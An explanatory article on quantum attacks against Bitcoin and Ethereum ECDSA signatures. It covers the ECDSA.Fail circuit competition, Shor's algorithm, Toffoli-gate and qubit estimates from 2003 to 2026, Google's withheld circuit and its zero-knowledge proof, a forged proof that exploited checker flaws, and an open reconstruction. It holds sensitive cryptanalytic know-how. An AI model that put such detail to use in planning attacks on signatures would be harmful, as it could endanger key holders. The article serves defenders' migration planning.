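# The ECDSA.Fail challenge: how people and AI agents lowered a resource estimate for a quantum attack on Bitcoin signatures

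## Bitcoin signatures, Shor's algorithm and what a resource estimate counts

ECDSA.Fail is a public competition to shrink one part of a quantum attack on the digital signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Eigen Labs, a blockchain software company, opened it on 30 May 2026. Entrants submit designs for a quantum circuit, the list of elementary operations a quantum computer would carry out, and a program checks each design and scores it by size. Entrants can write the circuit themselves or use AI agents, which are language models with tools and stored notes that can write, run and revise code over many steps. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than 100 participants and their agents had cut the score by 86% by 26 July 2026.

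No quantum computer can run the attack yet. The competition lowered a resource estimate, which is a count of the memory and operations a quantum computer would need for the attack. Such estimates help users of today's signatures judge how long they have to replace them, but the units are hard to interpret without some idea of what the machine would be doing.

### From private key to public key

ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, is the scheme that holders of bitcoin and ether use to authorise transactions. Each holder has a private key, which is a secret whole number used to produce signatures, and a public key, which anyone may see and use to check them. Bitcoin has no accounts in the banking sense. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group, explains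 that owning bitcoin means knowing the private key behind it. Anyone who could work out a private key from the public one could therefore sign as the owner, and one forged signature is enough for a theft that nobody can reverse.

An elliptic curve links the two keys. It is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, together with one extra element, the point at infinity, which plays the part of zero. The coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p, and all arithmetic wraps round at p as hours wrap round on a clock. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a curve with the name secp256k1. Its equation is y² = x³ + 7, and its prime is 2^256 − 2^32 − 977, a number of 78 decimal digits. The standard that defines it, Certicom Research's *SEC 2* (2010), also fixes a starting point on the curve, the base point G. (The name is a code: "sec" for Standards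 for Efficient Cryptography, "p" for arithmetic modulo a prime, 256 for the length in bits, "k" for a family of curves that allow fast arithmetic, and a serial number.)

Any two points on the curve can be added to give another point on the curve. The public key P is the base point G added to itself k times, written P = kG, where k is the private key. Because k can be 256 bits long, adding G one copy at a time would take too long. Instead, a computer doubles G repeatedly to get the series G, 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds the terms that sum to kG. This takes a few hundred operations, which an ordinary laptop completes in well under a second.

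Computing k from P is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. According to *Shor's discrete logarithm quantum algorithm for elliptic curves* (Proos and Zalka, 2003), the best known classical methods for curves of this kind are generic ones, which work in any group and exploit nothing special about the curve. The number of operations they need grows with the square root of the number of points. For secp256k1 that is about 2^128 operations, which would take some ten trillion years on a machine performing a billion billion per second. No one has proved that a shortcut is impossible, and Certicom Research says only that the problem is believed to take this much work. It rates the curve as about equal in strength to a 3,072-bit key for RSA, an older public-key system that relies on the difficulty of factoring.

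Elliptic-curve keys are short for the protection they give, which suits a blockchain. Their shortness is a drawback against a quantum computer, because the resources a quantum attack needs depend mostly on the length of the numbers. For this reason, Litinski (2023), in *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key*, expects 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography to be the first widely used system to be broken by quantum computers.

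### Adding two points

To add (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), where x₁ and x₂ differ, one first computes a slope λ and then the coordinates of the sum (x₃, y₃):

λ = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂

y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁

On a graph with ordinary numbers, λ is the slope of the line through the two points. The line meets the curve at a third point, and the mirror image of that point is the sum. In modular arithmetic, the plotted points no longer form a smooth curve, but the formulas still hold. Doubling a point requires a different formula for the slope, and two points that are mirror images add up to the point at infinity.

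The same equation modulo 17 gives a curve small enough to work through by hand. To add the points (1, 5) and (3, 0), we first compute the slope, (0 − 5)/(3 − 1) = −5/2. Dividing by 2 here means multiplying by its inverse, which is 9 because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The slope is therefore −5 × 9 = −45, which is 6 modulo 17. Then x₃ = 6² − 1 − 3 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17, and y₃ = 6 × (1 − 15) − 5 = −89, which is 13. The sum is (15, 13), which lies on the curve because 13² and 15³ + 7 both leave a remainder of 16.

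All of these steps were adding, subtracting and multiplying, except for finding 9, the inverse of 2 modulo 17. For large numbers, the usual way to find an inverse is Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainder. For 2 modulo 17, the chain has one step: 17 = 8 × 2 + 1, so 8 × 2 equals −1 modulo 17, and the inverse of 2 is −8, or 9. Proos and Zalka work through a longer example, the inverse of 96 modulo 257, which takes four divisions to reach a remainder of 1 and gives 83. It is hard to tell from the input how long the chain will be. A classical program stops when the chain ends, and finding the inverse is a small part of its work, but a quantum circuit can't stop at a point that depends on the input.

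### Shor's algorithm

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. Unlike a bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. A register of m qubits can be in a weighted combination of all 2^m strings of m bits, and a circuit acts on every string in the combination at once. Measurement returns only one string, at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights, so acting on every string at once is not useful by itself. Because the weights can be negative or complex numbers, they can cancel or reinforce one another. A quantum algorithm must use this interference to make useful answers likely to be measured.

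Peter Shor found in 1994 how to do this for discrete logarithms. The attacker knows two points, G and P, where P = kG and k is the private key. The quantum computer prepares two registers, u and v, in a superposition of all their possible values, and computes the point uG + vP into a third register, the accumulator. That point equals (u + kv)G, so lowering u by k and raising v by 1 leaves it unchanged. The results therefore repeat across the grid of all pairs (u, v) in the direction (−k, 1), which contains the private key.

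The quantum Fourier transform then makes this hidden period measurable. In the ideal case, the machine returns numbers c and d such that d = kc modulo the number of points in the group, and dividing d by c with the same modulus gives k. The attacker can check this candidate at once by computing kG and comparing it with P.

On the small curve, let G be the point (1, 5). Its multiples are (1, 5), (2, 10), (5, 9), (12, 1) and so on, up to the ninth, which is the point at infinity. If the public key is (5, 9), the private key is 3. The pairs u = 4, v = 1 and u = 1, v = 2 then lead to the same point, 7G. A measurement might return the pair (2, 6), which gives the private key as 6/2 = 3. A measured pair is useless if its first number, c, shares a factor with 9, the size of this group. The base point of secp256k1 generates a group of prime size, so any c other than zero works. On a real machine,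 the registers would run over 2^256 values, slightly more than the size of the group. The measured pairs would therefore fall near the ideal ones, and some classical post-processing would be needed to recover the key.

Almost all the work is in the middle step, computing uG + vP. A classical computer can prepare the doubled points G, 2G, 4G, ... in advance, and the same for P. For each bit of u and v that is 1, the quantum circuit then adds the matching point to the accumulator. With 256 bits in each register, that makes 512 point additions of the same form, which is why a competition about one point addition is relevant to the whole attack.

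### Logical qubits and Toffoli gates

So far we have assumed perfect qubits, but noise corrupts physical qubits, which *Quantum Arithmetic Circuits in Public-Key Cryptography* (Wang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the ones that exist in hardware, in superconducting circuits, trapped ions or photons. Error correction spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for faults. The number needed depends on the quality of the hardware and the length of the computation. Litinski puts it at hundreds or thousands, and one of his designs uses 1,152 physical qubits for each logical one. Estimates of the circuit itself count logical qubits, specifically the largest number in use at any one moment, because the machine must hold them all at once.

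The other figure is the number of Toffoli gates. A gate is an elementary operation on a few qubits. The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. It is the quantum counterpart of a logical AND, which binary arithmetic needs wherever a carry may arise. Under the usual methods of error correction, simpler gates, such as those that flip one qubit unconditionally or depending on one other qubit, take comparatively few resources. The Toffoli gate takes many more, because a standard construction builds it from seven T gates, each of which uses up a specially purified quantum state. Babbush and colleagues estimate that producing one such state takes 50,000 qubit-rounds, the equivalent of 5,000 physical qubits working through ten rounds of error correction.

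A Toffoli count measures how much work a computation takes, but only loosely how long it takes. In Litinski's comparison, a machine whose qubits interact only with their neighbours executes one Toffoli gate every four cycles, while a machine with the same amount of memory and some long-range connections executes around 50 per cycle. For the neighbour-only design, he uses the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates as the relevant measure, and ECDSA.Fail scores its entries by the same product. This product is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it leaves out how many gates can run in parallel, how data moves around the machine and the overhead of error correction, so the product alone isn't enough to work out a machine's physical size or running time.

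### Reversibility, scratch qubits and the price of division

Between measurements, every operation on a quantum computer must be reversible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the output. An ordinary AND is not reversible, because three different inputs give an output of 0. The Toffoli gate is reversible because it keeps both inputs alongside the result. Intermediate results in arithmetic therefore pile up in scratch qubits, and the circuit cannot simply overwrite them.

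A quantum computer also cannot leave intermediate values in its scratch qubits. Branches of a superposition interfere only if they end with the whole machine in the same state. In the small example, the pairs (4, 1) and (1, 2) both lead to the point 7G, and the algorithm works because nothing distinguishes the two branches except the registers u and v. If a scratch qubit still held a digit from an earlier step that was 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, the two branches would no longer interfere. The measurement would then not reveal the period, even if every point in the accumulator were correct. The computer must therefore return its scratch qubits to zero, a step called uncomputation.

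The classic way to clear scratch qubits is to compute the result, copy it out and run the whole computation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of gates. Wang and colleagues describe, step by step, a method that uses fewer gates: measuring the scratch qubit in a way that reveals nothing about the value it held. Half the time, this measurement changes the sign of some branches' weights, and the circuit must apply a correction. If a designer gets the correction wrong, the circuit still gives the right numbers on every test but spoils the interference.

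A point addition replaces the old point in the accumulator with the sum but leaves the slope λ in its own register. Proos and Zalka remove it with a second formula that gives the same slope from the new point: λ = −(y₃ + y₂)/(x₃ − x₂), where (x₂, y₂) is the addend, the point just added. In the toy sum this is −13/12, which is again 6, since the inverse of 12 modulo 17 is 10 and −130 reduces to 6. The circuit can thus compute λ from the old point, use it, and then cancel it against the value computed from the new point, which requires a second division.

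Division is the hardest part of point addition for a quantum circuit. The circuit's gates are fixed in advance and act on every branch of the superposition, but Euclid's algorithm needs a few steps in some branches and hundreds in others. Proos and Zalka call this the "quantum halting problem". The usual solution is to run a fixed number of steps, enough for the slow cases, with extra logic that makes the surplus steps harmless in the fast ones. Litinski's version repeats one block of operations 512 times. By his formulas, a modular addition of 256-bit numbers takes about 1,000 Toffoli gates, a multiplication about 150,000 and an inversion about 1.7 million. His complete point addition contains ten multiplications and four inversions, and the inversions account for roughly four-fifths of its 8.3 million gates. Later designs use considerably fewer gates, but division still accounts for most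 of them.

### From 512 additions to 28

A circuit can also save resources by performing fewer additions. *Windowed quantum arithmetic* (Gidney, 2019) showed how to apply windowing, an old classical programming technique, to quantum circuits. Windowing replaces several steps of calculation with a lookup in a table of precomputed results. For the attack on secp256k1, the designer splits the bits of u and v into groups of 16. Each group has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, and for each value a classical computer precomputes the multiple of G or P that the sixteen separate additions would have contributed. The quantum circuit looks up the right entry and adds it once.

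The lookup has to work on a superposition of all 65,536 values of the group. According to Gidney, it takes one Toffoli gate fewer than the table has entries, however long the entries are. Clearing the looked-up value afterwards takes far fewer gates, about twice the square root of the table size, or roughly 512. Classical preparation adds very little by comparison, because he estimates that, barring huge advances, an error-corrected quantum computer will be at least a billion times less efficient per operation than a classical one. Each further bit doubles the table, which limits the window size. For 256-bit keys, Litinski found 16 bits close to optimal, and Babbush and colleagues chose the same size.

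Windowing reduces the 512 additions to 32, and two further savings reduce them to 28. The accumulator starts empty, so the circuit can write the first table entry directly into it without an addition. The last three additions can also be skipped if a classical computer does more work after the measurement. In Litinski's version, skipping three windows leaves 48 bits of a key undetermined, and a classical search through the 2^48 candidates would take about a million processor-hours, at a few cents each.

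Babbush and colleagues state the resulting rule for the whole attack, and Long and colleagues use the same one:

Toffoli gates for the attack = (Toffoli gates for one point addition + 3 × 2^16) × 28

The term 3 × 2^16, or 196,608, accounts for the three table lookups that go with each windowed addition. The attack needs only 16 more logical qubits than the point addition, because the machine can measure the qubits of one window and reuse them for the next instead of holding all 512 bits of u and v at once.

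In the low-gate version of the circuit in Google's paper, a point addition takes at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates and 1,425 logical qubits. With the lookups, each addition comes to 2,296,608 gates, and 28 additions take about 64.3 million, compared with the paper's ceiling of 70 million for the complete attack. The rule leaves out some small items, such as clearing the tables and the Fourier transform, which Babbush and colleagues regard as negligible. The qubit total is 1,441, compared with a published ceiling of 1,450. Lookups account for less than a tenth of the gates in this sum, and the point additions account for the rest. Because the attack uses 28 additions, removing 100,000 gates from the point addition circuit removes 2.8 million from the attack.

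Windowing changes the kind of addend the point-addition circuit has to handle. When the machine goes bit by bit, each addend is a fixed point that the designer knows beforehand, so it takes up no qubits. With windows, the circuit looks up the addend in a table according to the quantum state of the window, so the addend differs between branches of the superposition and needs its own qubits during the addition. ECDSA.Fail set its entrants the easier task, with a fixed, classically known addend. A circuit from the competition therefore needs some adaptation, which takes some extra resources, before its gate count can be used in the 28-addition rule.

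## Resource estimates from 2003 to Google's paper of March 2026

Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key can fall for three reasons. A better circuit needs fewer logical qubits or fewer Toffoli gates. Better error correction uses fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. Researchers can also assume better hardware, which may not exist yet, with lower error rates, faster operations or links between distant qubits. Published totals often combine these improvements. Entrants to ECDSA.Fail could change only the circuit, so it helps to know how much of the earlier fall came from better circuits.

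### The first circuits, 2003 to 2020

Proos and Zalka made the first detailed estimate for elliptic curves in 2003. They put the attack on a 256-bit key at about 1,500 logical qubits, a quarter of their figure for a 3,072-bit RSA key. Their main aim was to save qubits, most of which were used by Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm works on pairs of numbers, and one number in each pair grows as the other shrinks, so both can fit into a register the size of one. Without shared registers, the total would have been 1,800 qubits. In a superposition, however, the boundary between the two numbers differs from branch to branch. Proos and Zalka ran the algorithm six million times on an ordinary computer, at six key lengths, to see how far the numbers strayed from their expected sizes. For 256-bit numbers the largest excess was 25 bits, and they allowed a margin of 32.

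Proos and Zalka also capped the quotients in the divisions. Branches that need a larger quotient come out wrong, but these are rare. They bound the loss at 12/n for an n-bit key, which is under 5% for Bitcoin's 256-bit keys. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few wrong branches, and later designs have relied on this too. For example, Babbush and colleagues require only that their circuits add correctly on at least 99% of inputs.

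The 2003 gate count was rougher because Proos and Zalka counted additions rather than individual gates. If each bit of an addition takes three Toffoli gates, as they suggest, their formulas give about 12 billion Toffoli gates with shared registers and 18 billion without.

In 2017, Roetteler, Naehrig and two colleagues at Microsoft replaced this kind of estimate with a full gate-by-gate design in *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms*. They wrote the point addition as a network of Toffoli gates and simulated it on an ordinary computer, which is feasible because such a network behaves like a classical program when its input is an ordinary string of bits. The attack needs at most 9n + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 10 logical qubits for an n-bit key. For a 256-bit key, that is 2,330 logical qubits, and the attack uses about 130 billion Toffoli gates.

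Both figures are higher than those of 2003. The extra qubits come from a different way of inverting numbers, a variant of Euclid's algorithm that works by halving and subtracting. It gives the exact answer on every input but leaves about 2n scratch qubits to clear. The higher gate count probably reflects more careful counting. In *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020), Häner, Jaques and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the newer one takes less than half as many T gates, so the 2003 total was almost certainly too low.

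Häner and colleagues kept the newer method but made it much less wasteful. Each round of the inversion has four possible cases, and the earlier circuit contained separate arithmetic for each. The new one first swaps the numbers into a standard arrangement, so it needs each piece of arithmetic only once. It also uses intermediate results before clearing them, whereas the earlier circuit copied them out, cleared the originals and later recomputed them. Windowing then reduced the number of point additions. The smallest version needs 2,124 logical qubits and about 7.4 billion T gates, 119 times fewer T gates than the 2017 circuit. Each Toffoli gate takes seven T gates, or four in a form that works in many places, so this corresponds to between one and two billion Toffoli gates.

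The same paper gives a version designed for speed, which needs 2,871 qubits, 22% more than the 2017 circuit, but has about 6,000 times fewer successive layers of T gates. A single resource estimate for the attack can therefore be misleading, because designers can use more qubits to reduce the running time, or more gates to reduce the number of qubits.

### Fifty million gates, or two hundred million

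The full title of the 2023 paper by Litinski, of the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, gives a figure of "only 50 million Toffoli gates" for computing a private key. That figure is per key, for an attacker who breaks many keys together. Attacks run in parallel need fewer gates per key because they can share each division. To invert two numbers, the machine inverts their product and then recovers each inverse by a multiplication, since 1/x₁ = x₂ × 1/(x₁x₂). With k attacks in parallel, each key takes 44 + 65/k million Toffoli gates, which is 109 million for one key, about 60 million each for four, and never less than 44 million.

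Each parallel attack needs another 3,000 logical qubits. Litinski notes that on a machine whose qubits interact only with their neighbours, the memory grows faster than the gate count falls, so the product of the two rises. The figure of 109 million gates for a single key is also lowered by reusing work. The first half of Shor's algorithm involves only the base point G, which is the same for every Bitcoin user, so Litinski reuses its result for several keys. Without parallel attacks or this reuse, Babbush and colleagues estimate that one key takes roughly 200 million gates, which is the fair figure to compare with their own.

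Litinski also shows how much hardware assumptions matter when the circuit stays the same. With neighbour-only connections, he arrives at 9.4 million physical qubits. A superconducting machine that completes a round of error correction every microsecond would take 3.8 hours per key. A trapped-ion machine with the same number of qubits and a round every millisecond would take 160 days. If the ions had some long-range connections, the time would drop to 16 hours and the machine would shrink to 6.9 million qubits, mostly because many gates could then run at once. (Babbush and colleagues describe the figure of about 9 million as one for a photonic machine, but Litinski gives it for superconducting qubits and ions. He measures photonic machines by the rate at which they produce entangled groups of photons.)

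These numbers assume a physical error rate one-tenth of the threshold above which error correction stops helping. Litinski estimates that at half the threshold, the machine could need four times as many qubits and take twice as long.

### The fewest qubits

*Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) instead saves memory by using a huge number of gates. Its circuit needs about 3.12n logical qubits plus smaller terms, compared with about 8n for the smallest circuit of Häner and colleagues. According to the trade publication Quantum Computing Report, the saving comes from compressing the output to a single bit with the Legendre symbol, which indicates whether a number is a square modulo p. Shor's algorithm finds a repeating pattern and doesn't need the points themselves. Pairs (u, v) that lead to the same point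 also lead to the same bit, so the pattern remains after compression.

Sources disagree on how many logical qubits the circuit needs for a 256-bit curve. Quantum Computing Report gives 1,098, which Babbush and colleagues round to 1,100. The specialist site PostQuantum (2026) traces the 1,098 to a typing error, since corrected, and says the figure is for a 224-bit curve. It gives about 1,193 for 256 bits. Babbush and colleagues put the gate count at more than 100 billion, almost as high as in 2017. A computation that long needs stronger error correction, so a circuit with few logical qubits can still require a very large machine.

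### Google's two circuits

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues announced two circuits for secp256k1 that kept both qubit and gate counts low. They withheld the designs and published only the circuits' sizes, with a cryptographic proof. For the whole attack, one circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates.

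The proof covers a single point addition. For this step, the low-qubit circuit needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, while the low-gate circuit needs at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Under the 28-addition rule, the whole attack would need 1,191 qubits and about 81 million gates with the low-qubit circuit, again somewhat below the published upper limits.

The table compares the circuits by logical qubits and Toffoli gates for one 256-bit key. The last column multiplies the two.

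| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proos and Zalka, 2003 | 1,500 | about 12 billion | 18 trillion |
| Roetteler and colleagues, 2017 | 2,330 | about 130 billion | 300 trillion |
| Häner and colleagues, 2020 | 2,124 | 1 to 2 billion | 2 to 4 trillion |
| Litinski, 2023 | 3,000 | about 200 million | 600 billion |
| Chevignard and colleagues, 2026 | about 1,200 | over 100 billion | over 100 trillion |
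| Babbush and colleagues, 2026, low-qubit | 1,200 | 90 million | 108 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026, low-gate | 1,450 | 70 million | 102 billion |

If PostQuantum's count is right, Google's low-qubit circuit uses as many qubits as Chevignard and colleagues' circuit but about a thousandth of the gates. Babbush and colleagues describe their gain over the most efficient earlier work as roughly tenfold. The rounded figures in the table give a factor of about six over Litinski, and part of that may come from his rounding. His circuit has 2,816 qubits (eleven registers of 256), which he rounded up to 3,000 to be safe.

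### Half a million physical qubits

To estimate the hardware these circuits need, Babbush and colleagues assume superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected to four neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. They describe this as a scaled-up version of processors that Google has already demonstrated. They use the surface code for error correction, which suits the grid because it needs operations only between neighbouring qubits. Under these assumptions, either circuit would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits.

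The running time follows almost directly from the gate count. After each Toffoli gate, the control electronics must read a measurement and select the next operation. Babbush and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for this reaction and add 50% for overhead. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. An attacker could run the first half, which involves only G, before a public key appears. The second half would then take about 9 or 12 minutes, close to the average of 10 minutes between Bitcoin blocks.

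Half a million physical qubits is almost twenty times fewer than Litinski's 9.4 million. The circuit accounts directly for only a factor of two, since it needs 1,450 logical qubits instead of 3,000. The remaining factor of nine comes from using fewer physical qubits per logical one. Litinski's neighbour-only machine has about 3,100 for each logical qubit of the circuit, partly because it sets aside as much working space as memory, while Google's has fewer than 350. Babbush and colleagues attribute the lower overhead partly to denser storage. Idle logical qubits sit in small, tightly packed patches of surface code, with extra checks across several patches to catch the errors that the smaller patches miss.

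The circuit also helps indirectly, because a computation with fewer steps can tolerate a higher chance of error at each step and so can use smaller patches. Babbush and colleagues don't say how much of the ninefold gain comes from this and how much from the denser storage. Hardware assumptions explain little of the difference, because both estimates assume similar error rates and connections only between neighbouring qubits.

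Babbush and colleagues estimate that a family of denser error-correcting codes could shrink the machine further, to close to 100,000 physical qubits, without any change to the circuits. Each qubit would then need connections to seven others, some of them far away on the chip, which nobody has yet demonstrated in a superconducting device. The researchers consider the larger, simpler machine more feasible to build.

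### Ten thousand atoms

Long-range connections are easier to make between neutral atoms, which laser beams can hold in place and move around a machine. At the end of March 2026, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimated what such a machine would need. Most of them work at Oratomic, a company in Pasadena that develops neutral-atom quantum computers. For the elliptic-curve attack, they took the two circuits of Babbush and colleagues as given, so the difference between the two machine sizes does not come from a better circuit.

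The reduction in physical qubits comes from the error-correcting code and from hardware that makes the code usable. In the surface code, each logical qubit has its own patch of hundreds of physical qubits. Cain and colleagues use codes in which many logical qubits share one block, and each check compares qubits that may lie far apart. One of their blocks stores 1,224 logical qubits, just enough for Google's low-qubit circuit, in 4,350 atoms, or fewer than four atoms each. The full machine has 11,961 atoms because it also needs atoms to carry out the checks, a separate block for computing and a supply of the special states for Toffoli gates. This is about ten atoms per logical qubit, compared with about 400 physical qubits per logical qubit for the same circuit on Google's grid.

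However, the attack would take about 264 days on the machine with 11,961 atoms, some 17,000 times as long as the 23 minutes on Google's. A factor of 1,000 comes from the hardware. Atoms are slow to move and read out, so Cain and colleagues allow a millisecond for each round of error correction, while a superconducting machine needs about a microsecond. The remaining factor of 17 comes from how the machine computes. Logical qubits that share a block are hard to address one at a time, so the machine transfers the ones it needs to the smaller computing block, performs the gates there one after another, and transfers them back. This takes about 250 rounds per Toffoli gate on average, while Google's estimate allows the equivalent of 15.

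The "10,000" in the title refers to a still smaller design with 9,739 atoms. Its computing block holds fewer logical qubits, so it spends more time on transfers. The formula that gives 264 days for the larger machine gives about 900 days for this one. Cain and colleagues also project that a machine with about 26,000 atoms could finish in 10 days by running up to 130 Toffoli gates at once. They call that estimate preliminary. It relies on codes they had not yet published and on parallel operations that earlier work had benchmarked in simulation, and only about ten at a time.

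The hardware assumptions are also somewhat stricter than Google's. The machine with 11,961 atoms needs a physical error rate of 0.07% for a 90% chance of success, while Babbush and colleagues assume 0.1%. With a larger memory block, an error rate of 0.093% is enough, but the total rises to 13,255 atoms. The estimate also assumes that a round takes one millisecond, whereas a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds.

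Cain and colleagues expect even denser codes to shrink their smallest machine by at most a factor of two. They write that substantially larger savings in atoms would probably require lower physical error rates and circuits that need fewer logical qubits. Reducing the number of Toffoli gates would shorten the running time proportionally, because their two smaller designs perform these gates one at a time.

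## A withheld circuit, a forged proof and an open reconstruction, March to June 2026

Cain and colleagues could plan a machine around Google's circuits without seeing them, because a hardware estimate requires only the number of qubits and gates. Checking those numbers is much harder without the circuits. Researchers normally publish their circuits in full, and Google's group had done so in its earlier work on breaking RSA.

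### Why Google withheld the design

Craig Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, had found the main improvement around the middle of 2025. In a blog post, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls that he meant to publish it, as he had with similar improvements, but met objections. The estimated resources needed for quantum attacks had fallen so steeply that a machine able to break real keys might exist within years. Gidney puts the chance of this at more than 10% but no more than 50%. If it happened, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and a detailed circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

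Babbush and colleagues justify the decision by citing the usual practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a product first tells its maker privately, then publishes the details after an embargo that leaves time for a repair. Software embargoes typically last a few months, but researchers often wait longer when the repair involves hardware or technical standards. Babbush and colleagues put elliptic-curve signatures in this hard-to-fix group. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Babbush and co-author Neven add that they had consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to follow their example.

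Google withheld the circuit but wanted to publish the resource counts, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing their signatures. But a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that its signatures are weak could lower that value even if the claim were false. Google therefore needed a way to convince sceptics that the counts were right without showing them the circuit.

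### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). A program adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the output, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. A reader can verify that this person knows two numbers that add up to 5, but cannot tell whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

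In Google's case, the secret input is the circuit, and the program is a checker that simulates it on an ordinary computer. The checker uses the circuit to add pairs of points on secp256k1, compares each result with the right answer, and counts the qubits and gates. If every answer is right and the counts stay within the stated limits, it outputs those limits and a hash of the circuit. A hash is a short value computed from the circuit, and in practice nobody can find two circuits with the same hash, so if Google ever releases the circuit, anyone can check that it is the one behind the proof.

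To turn this run into a proof, special software records the state of a simulated processor at each of several billion steps. Each state must follow from the previous one by fixed rules, so the whole run can be expressed as a very large set of equations. The software proves that the equations hold for each batch of about four million instructions, then merges the results into one short proof that anyone can check.

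A prover who could choose the test inputs could build a circuit that works only on those. The checker therefore derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that any change to the circuit also changes the tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass them all with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. The large number of tests guards against a cheat who keeps making small changes to a bad circuit to get new tests. With only 460 tests, each attempt could have about a 1% chance of passing, so the cheat would succeed after about a hundred attempts.

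Babbush and colleagues concede that the proof reveals two facts about their method: it uses windowing, and it runs an ordinary reversible circuit in superposition. Neither would surprise a specialist. They also note the irony that the proof's last layer relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Hoerder, 2026), a discussion on a mailing list of the US standards agency NIST, the cryptographer Simon Hoerder asked whether anyone had reviewed the result independently. He usually doubts claims of attacks whose details are secret and which no existing computer can run. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who runs the site PostQuantum, replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for a claim of this type, though this is true only if the checking program has no errors.

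### A forged proof

On 17 April 2026, Trail of Bits published its own proof, for a point-addition circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates. The qubit count was lower than that of either of Google's circuits, and the operation count was less than half of Google's limit of 17 million. No such circuit can exist, because a quantum circuit cannot multiply two numbers without Toffoli gates or something equivalent, but Google's verification software accepted the proof.

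Trail of Bits had forged the proof by exploiting flaws in the checking program. These flaws let a specially prepared circuit hide its Toffoli gates from the count and take steps that no quantum computer could perform. The circuit actually contained almost six million Toffoli gates. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had run and accepted its input, but the program should have rejected that input.

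Google patched the program and issued new proofs for the same two circuits. Trail of Bits stresses that the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. But for about two weeks the proof had been weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody could tell a forged proof from a genuine one by checking it. The revised paper acknowledges Keegan Ryan, the Trail of Bits researcher who found the flaws. He could find them only because Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions.

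Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs change what readers have to trust. Readers of Google's proof rely on programming languages, compilers and the people who write proof software, instead of the quantum circuit experts they would rely on for an ordinary paper.

Ryan also worked out from the published literature where Google had probably saved qubits. Several earlier designs stayed reversible by keeping one extra qubit for each of about 512 rounds of the inversion. A circuit of this kind could match Google's qubit count only by avoiding much of that overhead.

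### An open reconstruction

In early June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published two circuits that needed nearly the same resources as Google's, together with their full design and code. He had also co-authored the low-qubit circuit of Chevignard and colleagues. The table compares the counts in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) with Google's published limits for one point addition, before table lookups.

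| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, low-qubit | 1,175 | 2.70 million | 3.17 billion |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, low-gate | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |

By these counts, Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and 11% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's, although his abstract gives a gate reduction of 6.5% to 10%. Under the 28-addition rule, the whole attack would take about 58 million gates with his low-gate circuit, compared with 64 million with Google's. Google published upper limits, so the true difference could be smaller, but Gidney, who knows the hidden circuits, confirms that Schrottenloher slightly reduced the Toffoli count.

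The main idea came from a paper that Google researchers posted in October 2025, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025). Four of its authors also worked on the March paper. The October paper is about a quantum algorithm for a different problem, finding a polynomial that satisfies as many of a set of constraints as possible. That algorithm also depends on Euclid's algorithm, applied to polynomials instead of whole numbers. The current version of the abstract, from November 2026, mentions that the improvements also apply to Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms.

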